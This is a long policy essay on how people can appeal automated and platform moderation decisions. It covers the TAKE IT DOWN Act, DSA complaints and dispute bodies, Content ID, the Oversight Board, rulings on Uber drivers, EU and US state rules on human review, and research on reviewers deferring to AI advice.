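The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images published without the consent of the person they show, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' posts have had to offer a way to request removal. The request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement of the person's good-faith belief that they didn't consent, and contact details. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours, which is still a long time for someone whose colleagues are sharing it. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

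The person who posted the image has no matching right. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the Act, unlike US copyright law, has no counter-notice and no procedure for restoring content. If a stranger falsely reports a newspaper's photo of a protest, the newspaper can use any appeal the platform offers, but the Act doesn't require the platform to hear it, let alone by a certain date.

*The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) suggests that Congress may have deliberately left out an appeal procedure to spare victims further harm. Under the copyright procedure, a victim would have to sue her former partner to keep a picture offline, which would be cruel. But that is a reason to choose a different kind of review rather than to have none. For example, if somebody reports a photo of a fully dressed politician, an employee can see in seconds that it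 isn't an intimate image, without contacting anyone.

The Act also makes removal the safer choice for the platform. Leaving an image online after a valid request can cost up to $53,088. Ignoring a doubtful request with a 1% chance of being valid therefore has an expected cost of up to $531, more than a single post is likely to earn. Removing the image costs almost nothing, because the Act protects good-faith removals where the facts make an unlawful publication apparent, even if the image later proves lawful. The actual expected cost of ignoring the request is lower, since the Act punishes only a failure to "reasonably comply", but removal is still safer. The Regulatory Review adds that people who send fraudulent requests face no liability under the Act. The digital rights group EFF asked Congress for changes to protect lawful speech, but Congress didn't make them.

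So far, enforcement has concentrated on platforms that remove too little. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't answer removal requests or don't provide a request form (FTC, 2026). In May, the FTC warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn pictures of clothed people into sexual images. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained what to do if a platform hasn't removed an image within 48 hours. The agency doesn't appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet.

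Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* describes letters in which the agency's chairman asked platforms to number each request and explain any refusal to the person who made it. The chairman also suggested that platforms share digital fingerprints of removed images, so that the same picture can't reappear elsewhere. Sharing fingerprints would help victims a great deal, but it could spread a mistaken removal to every platform that uses the shared list.

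### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the broadest appeal system. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must generally give reasons. Under Article 20, the person then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must handle the complaint in a timely way, though Article 20 sets no specific deadline, and may not leave the decision to software alone. Small companies are exempt. A complaint doesn't suspend the removal.

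In the DSA's first two years, people in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions in this way, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, far more than courts could. But platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year. If they made five billion, which is probably too low an estimate, the appeal rate would be 1.7%.

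Complaint procedures also vary in quality. In October 2025, the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let people explain their side or attach evidence when they appealed. A newspaper whose violent footage was removed can't explain that it belongs to a news report if it can only press a button marked "disagree". Fines for such failures can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

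Article 21 adds independent dispute bodies, which national regulators certify and platforms largely pay for. These bodies normally have 90 days to decide. Platforms must cooperate with them in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six social media platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and found about half of them eligible. It took 65 days on average to decide.

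| Type of dispute | Eligible | Decided after seeing the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left a reported post online | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | over 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |

These figures come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, and it did so in 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions (72%). In disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, it asked for the content more than 4,600 times and received it fewer than 100 times. The 35% in the last row is therefore weak evidence about suspensions in general, because it covers only the few that platforms were able and willing to document.

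A user who wins by default may not get her account back, because the decision doesn't bind the platform, and a platform that didn't send the content has little reason to act on it. The centre writes that it hears from frustrated users every week. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the content. YouTube at first sent nothing, on the grounds that the centre lacked privacy safeguards for users' data (The Sun Malaysia). The centre could therefore decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes in its first reporting period, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement and begun to send content.

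Default decisions also inflate overturn rates. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. Neither rate measures how many people got their posts back. Complainants against TikTok eventually got what they wanted 69% of the time, and those against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, less than 7%. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and their co-authors for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in presenting dispute bodies as useful, although the Meta figure does not make the system look good.

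The quickest benefit of a dispute body comes before it decides a case. When User Rights forwards a complaint, the platform can review the post again and correct its decision, which settled 35.8% of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Much of a dispute body's value may therefore lie in getting a platform employee to read the complaint.

### YouTube's copyright disputes

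Failing to respond has more useful consequences in Content ID, YouTube's private system for copyright claims. Record companies, film studios and other rights holders give YouTube reference copies of their works, and software compares each upload with these copies. When it finds a match, YouTube blocks the video, pays the advertising revenue to the rights holder or only counts the views, depending on the rights holder's settings.

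Suppose a music teacher uploads a lesson and the software recognises ten seconds of a song. The steps are as follows:

1. The teacher disputes the claim, for example because she thinks the law allows short quotations. The rights holder has 30 days to respond, and if it doesn't, the claim expires.
2. If the rights holder rejects the dispute, the teacher can appeal. The rights holder now has seven days, after which the claim again expires.
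3. If it still disagrees, it has to send a formal request under US copyright law. YouTube then removes the video and gives the teacher's channel a warning, or strike. Three strikes within 90 days can end the channel.
4. The teacher can send a counter-notice under the same law, and YouTube restores the video two to three weeks later unless the rights holder sues.

If the claim blocks the video, the teacher can skip the first step and appeal directly, so she waits at most seven days instead of 37. If the claim affects only the revenue, the video stays online and the longer deadline does less damage. YouTube also holds the money during the dispute and later pays it to whoever wins. This covers all revenue since the claim began if she disputes within five days of the claim, but otherwise only revenue earned after she disputes.

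The design is sensible because the wait is shorter when the loss is harder to repair. The teacher also keeps her video by default if the other side doesn't answer. The weak point is that the rights holder judges objections to its own claim. An uploader who persists also risks a strike, even if she is right.

In the first half of 2021, the first period for which YouTube published figures, Content ID produced about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of the disputes. The threat of a strike probably deters some uploaders with good arguments from disputing a claim, but most who used a hit song without permission have no grounds for a dispute.

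### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that began work in 2020, can make binding decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Users can turn to it after Meta has rejected their appeal. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and a standard case is supposed to take about 90 days from when the Board chooses it. Since 2023, the Board has also had an expedited procedure for posts with urgent real-world consequences, with decisions made within 48 hours to 30 days.

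The Board first used the expedited procedure for two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas. One showed dead and injured people, including children, near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Instagram's software removed it in November 2023 and rejected the user's appeal, with no human review either time. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen only when the Board took up the case. The Board published its decision on 19 December, about five weeks after the video was posted.

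Someone whose appeal is expedited gets a binding answer within a month, which is a better result than a dispute body can offer, but an individual can't count on it. No one is entitled to the expedited procedure, however urgent the post, and the Board decides very few of the appeals it receives. In 2023 it received almost 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, or about one for every 7,500 appeals.

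### A news video two days before an election

Suppose a local news site posts a genuine recording of a candidate promising a developer a building permit. The video goes up at eight on Thursday evening, three days before polls close, and gets 40,000 views in the first 24 hours. Daily views would then halve each day, but at eight on Friday evening the platform's software wrongly classifies the recording as fake and removes it. The site complains within minutes, and three weeks later an employee restores the video and apologises.

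Without the removal, the video would have had another 20,000 views by Saturday evening, 10,000 more before the polls closed, and about 10,000 after the election. Three weeks later, on the same pattern, it would get less than one view a day. The site can post the video again and may even get some attention for the mistake, but it can't recover the 30,000 views lost before the polls closed. The platform still counts the case as a successful appeal. EU rules require platforms to publish the median time they take to handle complaints, but this video and an old holiday photo count equally in that median.

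Three weeks is also much faster than the average at Appeals Centre Europe. None of the formal deadlines would guarantee the site an answer before the election.

| Route | Longest time to an answer | Effect if the site wins |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform under the DSA | No fixed limit | The platform restores the video |
| Complaint about a service's own measures against terrorist content | 2 weeks | The service restores the video |
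| Examination of a terrorist-content order from another country | 72 hours | The order lapses |
| Dispute body under the DSA | Normally 90 days | A recommendation |
| Oversight Board, standard | About 90 days from selection | A binding decision |
| Oversight Board, expedited | 30 days from selection | A binding decision |
| Take It Down Act | No appeal | None |

The site might have been better off with a hearing before the removal. Under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, a very large platform that wants to remove a recognised media organisation's content for breaking its rules must first give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. The site could have sent the original recording on Friday night and kept the video online. But the rule doesn't apply when the platform acts against illegal content or meets its DSA duty to reduce serious risks,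 which include risks to elections. A platform could argue that this exception covers a suspected fake two days before a vote, and remove the video without hearing from the site first.

The platform's worry is reasonable. If the recording were a convincing fake, 30,000 people might watch it before voting, and a correction on Monday would come too late to help the candidate, just as the restored video came too late to help the news site. Neither error can be undone after the vote, so the platform should focus on checking posts in the days before it. If 200 election posts a day were in dispute during the last week and each took half an hour to check, the work would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 people. Nobody has to certify the urgency, because the election date is public. During the check, a warning label would do less damage than removal if the video proved genuine.

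### Individual appeals or better systems

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks faster appeals would still miss the main problem. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she criticises treating moderation as a series of separate rulings about speech, each of which a court-like body can correct. Platforms make so many decisions that errors are inevitable. The important choices come earlier, when a company sets the threshold for its software and decides how many people to hire for each language and how many lawful posts it will remove to catch one harmful one. An appeal usually leaves those choices unchanged. It also depends on who complains, and those people may not be typical.

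Suppose a platform removes ten million posts a month and 5% of the removals are wrong. If one in a hundred of the 500,000 wronged users appeals and wins, the platform restores 5,000 posts. A better threshold that lowered the share of wrong removals to 4% would spare 100,000 users without any of them having to appeal. Douek would therefore have regulators examine the organisation itself. Her proposals include separating the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and government relations, keeping records of how decisions were made, and requiring companies to publish plans and open them to outside scrutiny.

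A company can't improve its threshold for removing posts without knowing which removals were wrong, and people who appeal supply examples free of charge. In 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples. The Oversight Board took the case and recommended better detection of text in images. Meta changed its software, and in one month of 2023, according to the Board, the change sent more than 2,000 posts to human reviewers that the software would previously have removed. The appeal helped other users who never appealed because the Board looked for the cause of the error and pressed Meta to fix it.

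If a platform wrongly removes a news site's video two days before an election and the site loses its audience, the site also has an individual claim to a remedy, because lowering the platform's error rate from 5% to 4% doesn't restore the video.

The dispute bodies offer some evidence on whether individual cases reveal wider faults. The Slovak organisation digiQ submitted hateful posts that platforms had left online, most of them in Slovak, and Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the cases it could review. According to digiQ, the posts had escaped automatic filters or nobody had assessed them, which suggests a weakness in how platforms handle a small language. The centre's head, Thomas Hughes, told Courthouse News that the centre is beginning to see recurring failures across disputes, but he did not accuse platforms of systematically breaking the law.

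This only partly supports the reply. An organisation that searches for hateful posts and submits them in bulk is doing something closer to an audit than an ordinary appeal. Finding the pattern also hasn't fixed it. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in cases from digiQ and two similar groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. It has passed the patterns on to EU regulators, who can investigate a platform's whole system under the DSA. This is roughly the kind of oversight Douek wants, with complaints as one source of information.

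The 50 million reversals don't settle the argument, because they provided many remedies but also suggest that platforms make many mistakes. Even the trend in the overturn rate would be hard to interpret. If a platform halved its errors and complaints also fell by half, the rate would stay at 30%.

Following particular errors would provide better evidence. An auditor could take 200 successful appeals, find posts that the platform had removed for the same reasons, and check after three months how many were back online and whether the software was still removing similar new posts. A random sample of uncontested removals would show which errors never lead to an appeal, for instance because the complaint form isn't available in the user's language. If the same faults turned up in both groups, appeals would be a good guide to the system's weaknesses, but Douek's case would be much stronger if the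 sample contained many kinds of error that no one had appealed.

Platforms could also use a successful appeal to correct other removals of the same content. The Take It Down Act already requires them to search for identical copies when they remove an intimate image. They could run the same kind of search when they restore a post, so that a journalist's successful appeal also restores the copies other people had shared.

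## Who reviews the decision, and how thoroughly

When a platform restores every copy of a post after one successful appeal, it repeats any mistake the reviewer made across all of those copies. A reviewer who spent only a minute on the appeal may have decided it wrongly.

The thoroughness of a review depends on five things:

- the reviewer's independence from whoever made the first decision;
- the authority to change that decision;
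- evidence besides the system's output;
- enough time to examine that evidence;
- freedom to depart from the output without suffering for it.

A review can fail because the reviewer has too little time or a reason to uphold the original decision, even if everything else is in place. Suppose a suspended courier's appeal reaches an employee in another department who can reopen accounts and has her receipt and the device log, but must close 30 cases an hour. In two minutes, the employee will probably read the fraud score and little else. Another employee may have an hour for each case but must justify only reopened accounts to a manager, which makes it easier to leave an account closed.

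Under Colorado's 2026 act, the reviewer must have training, authority and evidence, and must not default to the system's output, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026). The August draft of the rules added independence. Where feasible, the reviewer should be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate, and management may not steer or punish the reviewer.

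The draft set no minimum time for a review, but companies would have to record when each one took place, so a regulator could find the ones that lasted 40 seconds. They would also have to record what evidence was available to the reviewer. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asks for records of what reviewers considered. Only those records would show whether a reviewer had opened the courier's receipt in the file.

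SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), written for the securities industry, argues that a reviewer's competence and authority matter more than organisational separation. That is partly right, because an outsider who can't read a device log can do little to help the courier. But the engineer who built the fraud model understands the log best and also has the most reason to defend the score. The engineer can explain the log and let the reviewer decide.

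### Drivers against Uber and Ola

Suspended platform workers lose their income at once, so many disputes about human review come from them. The best-known rulings are from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which decided cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola on 4 April 2023. Both companies had their European headquarters in the Netherlands.

In one case, drivers from Britain and Portugal challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that employees in a specialist team had examined the accounts, so the decisions were not "solely" automated and Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber hadn't shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. For instance, Uber hadn't explained how qualified the employees were or shown that any of them had spoken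 to the drivers.

Under the ruling, the company must prove that its reviewers contribute to the decision. This is sensible, since a driver can't know what happened in an office in another country. The ruling also means that a company can't take a decision outside Article 22 by adding an employee who approves whatever the software proposes.

The case against Ola shows that software can reduce a driver's income without suspending them. The court required Ola to explain how it calculated drivers' fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles, and how it used them. A driver who gets fewer rides because of a score may never notice there is a decision to appeal.

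The drivers gained less in practice than the rulings suggest. The court ordered Uber to explain its decisions or pay a penalty for each day of delay. In October 2023, three years after the drivers sued, another Amsterdam court found that Uber owed €584,000 for failing to comply in full.

### The 2026 fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority, the case began in 2020, when the French human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL worked with the Dutch authority on the case.

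The Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the practices date from 2018 to 2022.

Uber is challenging the fine. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), Uber says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions.

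The figure of 126 drivers is a reasonable argument about the size of the fine, though it leaves out everyone Uber suspended temporarily. It does little to justify leaving the decisions to software, because one employee could have spent two hours on each of those drivers and finished in 252 hours, or less than two months.

The fine goes to the Dutch state, and drivers who want compensation have to claim it separately. A penalty of this size should make other platforms hire reviewers, but it came six years after the complaint, too late to help a driver who couldn't pay the rent in 2020.

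### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024, partly to close such gaps. Its rules on automated systems cover self-employed workers as well as employees. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply without undue delay, and within two weeks at most. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

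If these rules covered the courier whose account the software suspended on Thursday night, the platform would need an employee on duty at that hour, even to block new deliveries until morning. If the software flags 40 accounts a night and each takes five minutes to review, the work takes three hours and 20 minutes, so a large platform could meet the requirement. A small platform with two flags a week might have to pay someone to be on call.

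Some of these decisions need only a brief review, as an incident in Italy shows. In October 2022, the rider Sebastian Galassi died in a road accident in Florence while delivering for Glovo. The next day, Glovo's system sent him a message saying it had closed his account because he had broken its terms. The Italian data protection authority investigated and in 2024 fined Glovo's Italian subsidiary €5 million. An employee who looked at the account for a minute would probably have stopped the message.

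The directive is less strict about how long the review takes. At $100 a day, two weeks cost the courier $1,400, and the directive doesn't require the platform to reopen her account in the meantime. It also doesn't say how carefully the human reviewer must consider the original suspension. An employee who confirms 60 suspensions an hour might satisfy a literal reading, so the Amsterdam court's objection to symbolic involvement will remain useful.

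Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The European Commission still has to check whether each country's law does what the directive requires. In a country that missed the deadline, the courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. She can ask a court to read existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, rely on the GDPR, or perhaps sue the state for her loss. Some countries already had partial rules. Since 2021, for example, Spain has required companies to tell workers' representatives about algorithms that affect working conditions, which helps a union find a pattern but doesn't give a suspended rider an appeal.

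### Two California rules

California's privacy regulations apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as work, housing or credit. Companies that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation*. The regulations also cover termination and decisions about independent contractors, according to Littler Mendelson's *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations On Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges* (2025). A self-employed courier can therefore benefit if the platform is large enough.

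The regulations generally let people opt out, so that a person rather than software has to make the decision. Lowenstein Sandler (2025) notes important exceptions to this right, including one for companies that offer an appeal to a human reviewer who understands the system's output, considers what the person appealing submits and has authority to change the decision.

The company therefore chooses which protection people get. An opt-out resembles prior review because the person avoids the software from the start, whereas an appeal helps only after the software has decided. Most companies will probably prefer appeals, which take less staff time. If 5% of a platform's 10,000 couriers opted out, staff would have to monitor 500 accounts by hand all year. If the platform instead suspended 100 couriers and ten appealed, staff would have ten cases to read. The exception makes sense for fraud checks,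 since thieves would be the first to opt out, but it is harder to justify for a decision that can wait.

The No Robo Bosses Act, which California's governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers discipline and dismissal from July 2027. According to National Law Review (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee that this happened. The employee can also ask for a description of the data. The act excludes gig workers, so it does not protect the courier.

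The corroborating person may use other relevant information, such as personnel files and work product, but doesn't have to look beyond the data that produced the system's output. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because it logged 11 late arrivals. If the clock at her entrance runs ten minutes fast, a manager who rereads the log will find the same 11. The supervisor who saw her arrive could correct the error, but the act doesn't require anyone to consult that supervisor.

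The two rules may also interact badly. If the manager studies other evidence and is free to disagree, the software arguably no longer substantially replaces human decision-making, so the privacy regulations wouldn't apply. The packer would then get a careful first decision but no right to an appeal. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the thresholds of the California regulations and Colorado's act as vastly different. Colorado's is lower, so the packer could more easily keep her right to a review there.

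Employees also have few remedies under the No Robo Bosses Act. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are mainly responsible for enforcing it. An employee can sue on the state's behalf for a civil penalty of $500 per violation, but can't recover lost wages or damages for distress under the act. If the packer earned $900 a week and needed eight weeks to find another job, she would lose $7,200 in wages. The $500 penalty gives an employer little financial reason to pay for a careful check. A bill in the US Congress would let workers sue for their actual losses, but it has little support.

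### Do reviewers catch the machine's errors?

These laws assume that a person who looks at a decision will notice when the software is wrong. Experiments give reason for doubt.

In a study published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. They followed the discriminatory advice about as often as the fair advice, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination.

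In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates of different races. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI was severely biased towards one group, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time.

Expertise makes reviewers less likely to be misled by wrong automated advice, but it doesn't fully protect them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with assessments that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Training in AI doesn't fully protect reviewers either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors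 in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of such training, advice from a language model on six cases. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no errors.

The time a reviewer has also matters. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to make a prediction after seeing an AI's answer. Participants were more likely to disagree with the AI's wrong answers when they had more time. Real appeals take longer than 25 seconds, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reviewer needs ten minutes or an hour. But it suggests that a quota of 30 cases an hour makes reviewers less likely to catch wrong decisions.

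People may defer too readily to advice from humans as well as machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants did not generally follow an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. If people lean on whatever answer they see first, a colleague's earlier decision can also mislead a reviewer.

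None of these experiments tested an appeal. The participants had to find the error themselves, whereas the courier tells the reviewer that she bought a new phone and attaches the receipt. A reviewer who knows where to look should do better. But reviewers may also face pressures that the participants didn't, such as a manager who counts their cases or the risk of embarrassing a colleague.

A simple remedy is to hide the score until the reviewer has read the evidence and written down a provisional answer. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that measures of this kind reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. Participants disliked the most effective measures the most, so a company that chooses a screen design by asking its reviewers which they prefer may choose the wrong one.

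A company can also measure directly how many errors its reviewers catch. Each month, it could mix 50 old suspensions that it knows to be wrong into the normal caseload. If the reviewers reverse 20 of them, they are missing 60% of the errors, and the company should find out why before it describes the review as a safeguard.

Colorado's adopted rules reflect a similar suspicion about the first decision. According to the text quoted in Staney (2026), *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the state presumes that a candidate's score materially influenced the decision if the recruiter saw it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree. Crenshaw had objected that an earlier version confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may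 independently reach the same conclusion as the software. That can certainly happen, but reviewers are poor judges of whether a score influenced them. An employer who wants to prove independence can have the recruiter decide before seeing the score.

The same evidence bears on an objection from lenders. In one example in the August draft, software advises against promoting a developer, and two employees review the advice. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), AFSA asks what a third person could add. A third person would add very little if the first two judged the developer's work for themselves. But if both began with the software's recommendation, they may have made the same mistake, and a third person who began with her work could find it.

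### An AI reviewer

An AI system could read the courier's appeal at seven in the morning and answer a minute later, in her own language. Fatigue or fear of her manager would not affect its decision. Someone losing $100 a day may be better off with a fairly good answer now than with a better one in two weeks.

The main technical objection to having a second AI system review the decision is that the two systems may share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

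A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide this. If couriers appeal 10,000 suspensions, of which 1,000 are wrong, and an AI reviewer decides 90% of the appeals correctly, it makes 1,000 mistakes. It could make them by upholding wrong suspensions, overturning correct ones, or both.

| Where the reviewer's mistakes fall | Wrong suspensions upheld | Right suspensions lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 100 | 900 |
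| Concentrated where the first system erred | 600 | 400 |

In the second row, the reviewer misses 60% of the errors it was meant to find. A platform that reports only the 90% would look equally good in both rows. Human reviewers can have the same weakness if they rely on the score, so a fair comparison is between an AI reviewer and the people the platform actually employs, working under their usual quotas.

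Another objection is that the courier may want a person to understand what happened to her and take responsibility for the answer. A person can also decide that a rule shouldn't apply to an unusual case. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a simulated appeal that researchers had earlier given to US federal judges. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges had done roughly the opposite. Many people would prefer the model's consistency in a tax dispute but a judge's sympathy in an eviction case. Newer models may behave differently, and a company could instruct one to consider hardship, but the courier would still have nobody to hold responsible.

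Where Article 22 gives a courier a right to human intervention, an AI can't replace a human reviewer, but it could review the appeal first. A platform might let the AI reopen an account at once when the appeal clearly succeeds, and send every other appeal to an employee who doesn't see the AI's conclusion. The AI's mistakes would then delay a courier's reinstatement but never cause a final rejection. Thieves would try to persuade the AI to reopen accounts, so the platform might hold back payouts from reopened accounts for a day.

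### Colorado's limits on AI assistance

Under the August draft of Colorado's rules, automated decision-making technology "may not assist" in a human review. The aim is understandable, since advice strongly influences people. Taken literally, the ban conflicts with another part of the draft, under which a review may consist of correcting software that may have malfunctioned and repeating the decision. A reviewer can hardly do that without using the software.

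A complete ban would also hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. If the courier writes in Spanish and the reviewer reads only English, a translation program lets the reviewer consider her argument today. The ban may never have covered such programs, because the act excludes tools that only summarise, organise or translate information for a person to review, but a cautious company might have avoided them anyway.

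According to Mondaq, the October revision clarified that automated decision-making technology may not perform the review, but tools outside that definition may summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information.

The October version makes a better distinction, but summaries deserve more suspicion than translations. Suppose the courier sends four pages, and a program reduces them to "user disputes device change and requests reinstatement". The summary is accurate but leaves out the receipt, and a reviewer with two minutes will read only the summary. A program that drafts the reasons can do similar harm, because it is easiest for the reviewer to sign the draft. Companies could let software arrange the file and highlight contradictions, but require the reviewer to open each document the courier sent.

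### Appeals written with AI

People who appeal can also use AI to find the right form, organise their evidence and write in the tone that officials expect. Several companies now sell such help to patients whose health insurers have refused care. One of them, Claimable, has reported that around 80% of its appeals succeed. That is close to the rate for all appeals in Medicare Advantage, so it isn't evidence that letters written with AI are more persuasive. AI may mainly increase the number of people who appeal.

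There is still little good evidence on how AI tools that help people file appeals affect caseloads. The Dallas experiment with a property-tax chatbot found that more owners filed without a human agent, but it did not measure how much work their appeals caused. There is some evidence from courts that these tools can create extra work. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which filings contained material that AI had invented, often precedents that don't exist. Many came from people without lawyers. Somebody has to check each citation, and an honest person with a good case may lose credibility because of a program's mistake.

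Programs that write appeal letters also weaken the economic argument for relying on appeals. In Shavell's theory, the effort of appealing discourages people who know they are in the wrong. If a program can write a convincing letter in a minute, that effort is negligible for both the courier and the thief. Fluent writing then no longer helps reviewers tell them apart, so reviewers will have to depend more on evidence that a program can't easily produce, such as a restaurant's confirmation that the courier collected an order in person.

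Suppose a platform receives 50 appeals a week and spends half an hour on each, for a total of 25 hours. If AI helps more people write appeals and the number rises to 200, the same staff can spend only seven and a half minutes on each. If the 150 new appeals are as strong as the old ones, of which 40% succeeded, they include 60 from people who should get their accounts back and would not otherwise have appealed. The platform would be wrong to treat the increase as abuse before examining a sample. A length limit, or a form with fields for the disputed fact and the proof, would save reviewers time without excluding anybody.

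### Three grades of review

Giving every appeal the most thorough review would take time away from the most serious cases. CCIA makes this argument against Colorado's rules, warning that imposing the same duties for minor and serious decisions would spread a company's resources thin. AFSA reports that one lender expects to spend more than $200,000 to prepare for 10 to 15 employment decisions a year. That is over $13,000 per decision in the first year, even with 15 decisions, although most of it presumably pays for setting up the process.

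SIFMA goes further and wants companies to be able to refuse reviews of high-volume decisions, such as rejected credit card applications, if they have disclosed the criteria. But disclosure doesn't help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debts, whereas a brief review would, and it needn't cost much. The following design keeps the review but varies how much work goes into it.

| | Quick check | Full review | Panel |
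|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for | Clerical errors, such as a wrong date or mixed-up names | Disputed facts or judgement | Grave and lasting harm, such as a permanent ban from someone's main source of income |
| Reviewer | Any trained employee who can correct the record | One person who had no part in the decision | Three people, at least one from outside the organisation |
| Evidence | The disputed entry and the proof | The whole file and the person's own account | The same, with a chance to speak to the panel |
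| Working time | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours for each member |
| Use of AI | May find the error and propose the correction | May translate and arrange the file | The same, with every summary open to the person |

When sorting appeals, an organisation that wants to save money will be tempted to treat most of them as clerical. The employee who does the quick check should therefore be able to correct a decision but not confirm it. If they find no obvious error, the appeal moves on to a full review without a new application. In the courier's case, the employee would first check whether the log shows two phones with the same number. If that doesn't settle the matter, a reviewer would read her receipt and perhaps call her.

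Suppose the platform with 200 appeals a week gives each one a quick check, which takes about 17 hours in total. If the check settles 80 appeals, and the rest go on to 110 full reviews and ten panels, the week's work takes about 187 hours. Without the quick check, 190 full reviews and ten panels would take 250 hours, and the 80 people with simple errors would wait in the same queue as everyone else.

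A panel of three reviewers is worth its cost only if its members judge independently. If they do, and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right in about 90% of cases. But if all three start from the same fraud score and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single reviewer. Each member should write down a view before seeing the score or hearing the others. A panel also takes days to assemble, so when the person appealing is losing income, one reviewer should be able to reopen the account until the panel meets.

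## What must remain however urgent the case

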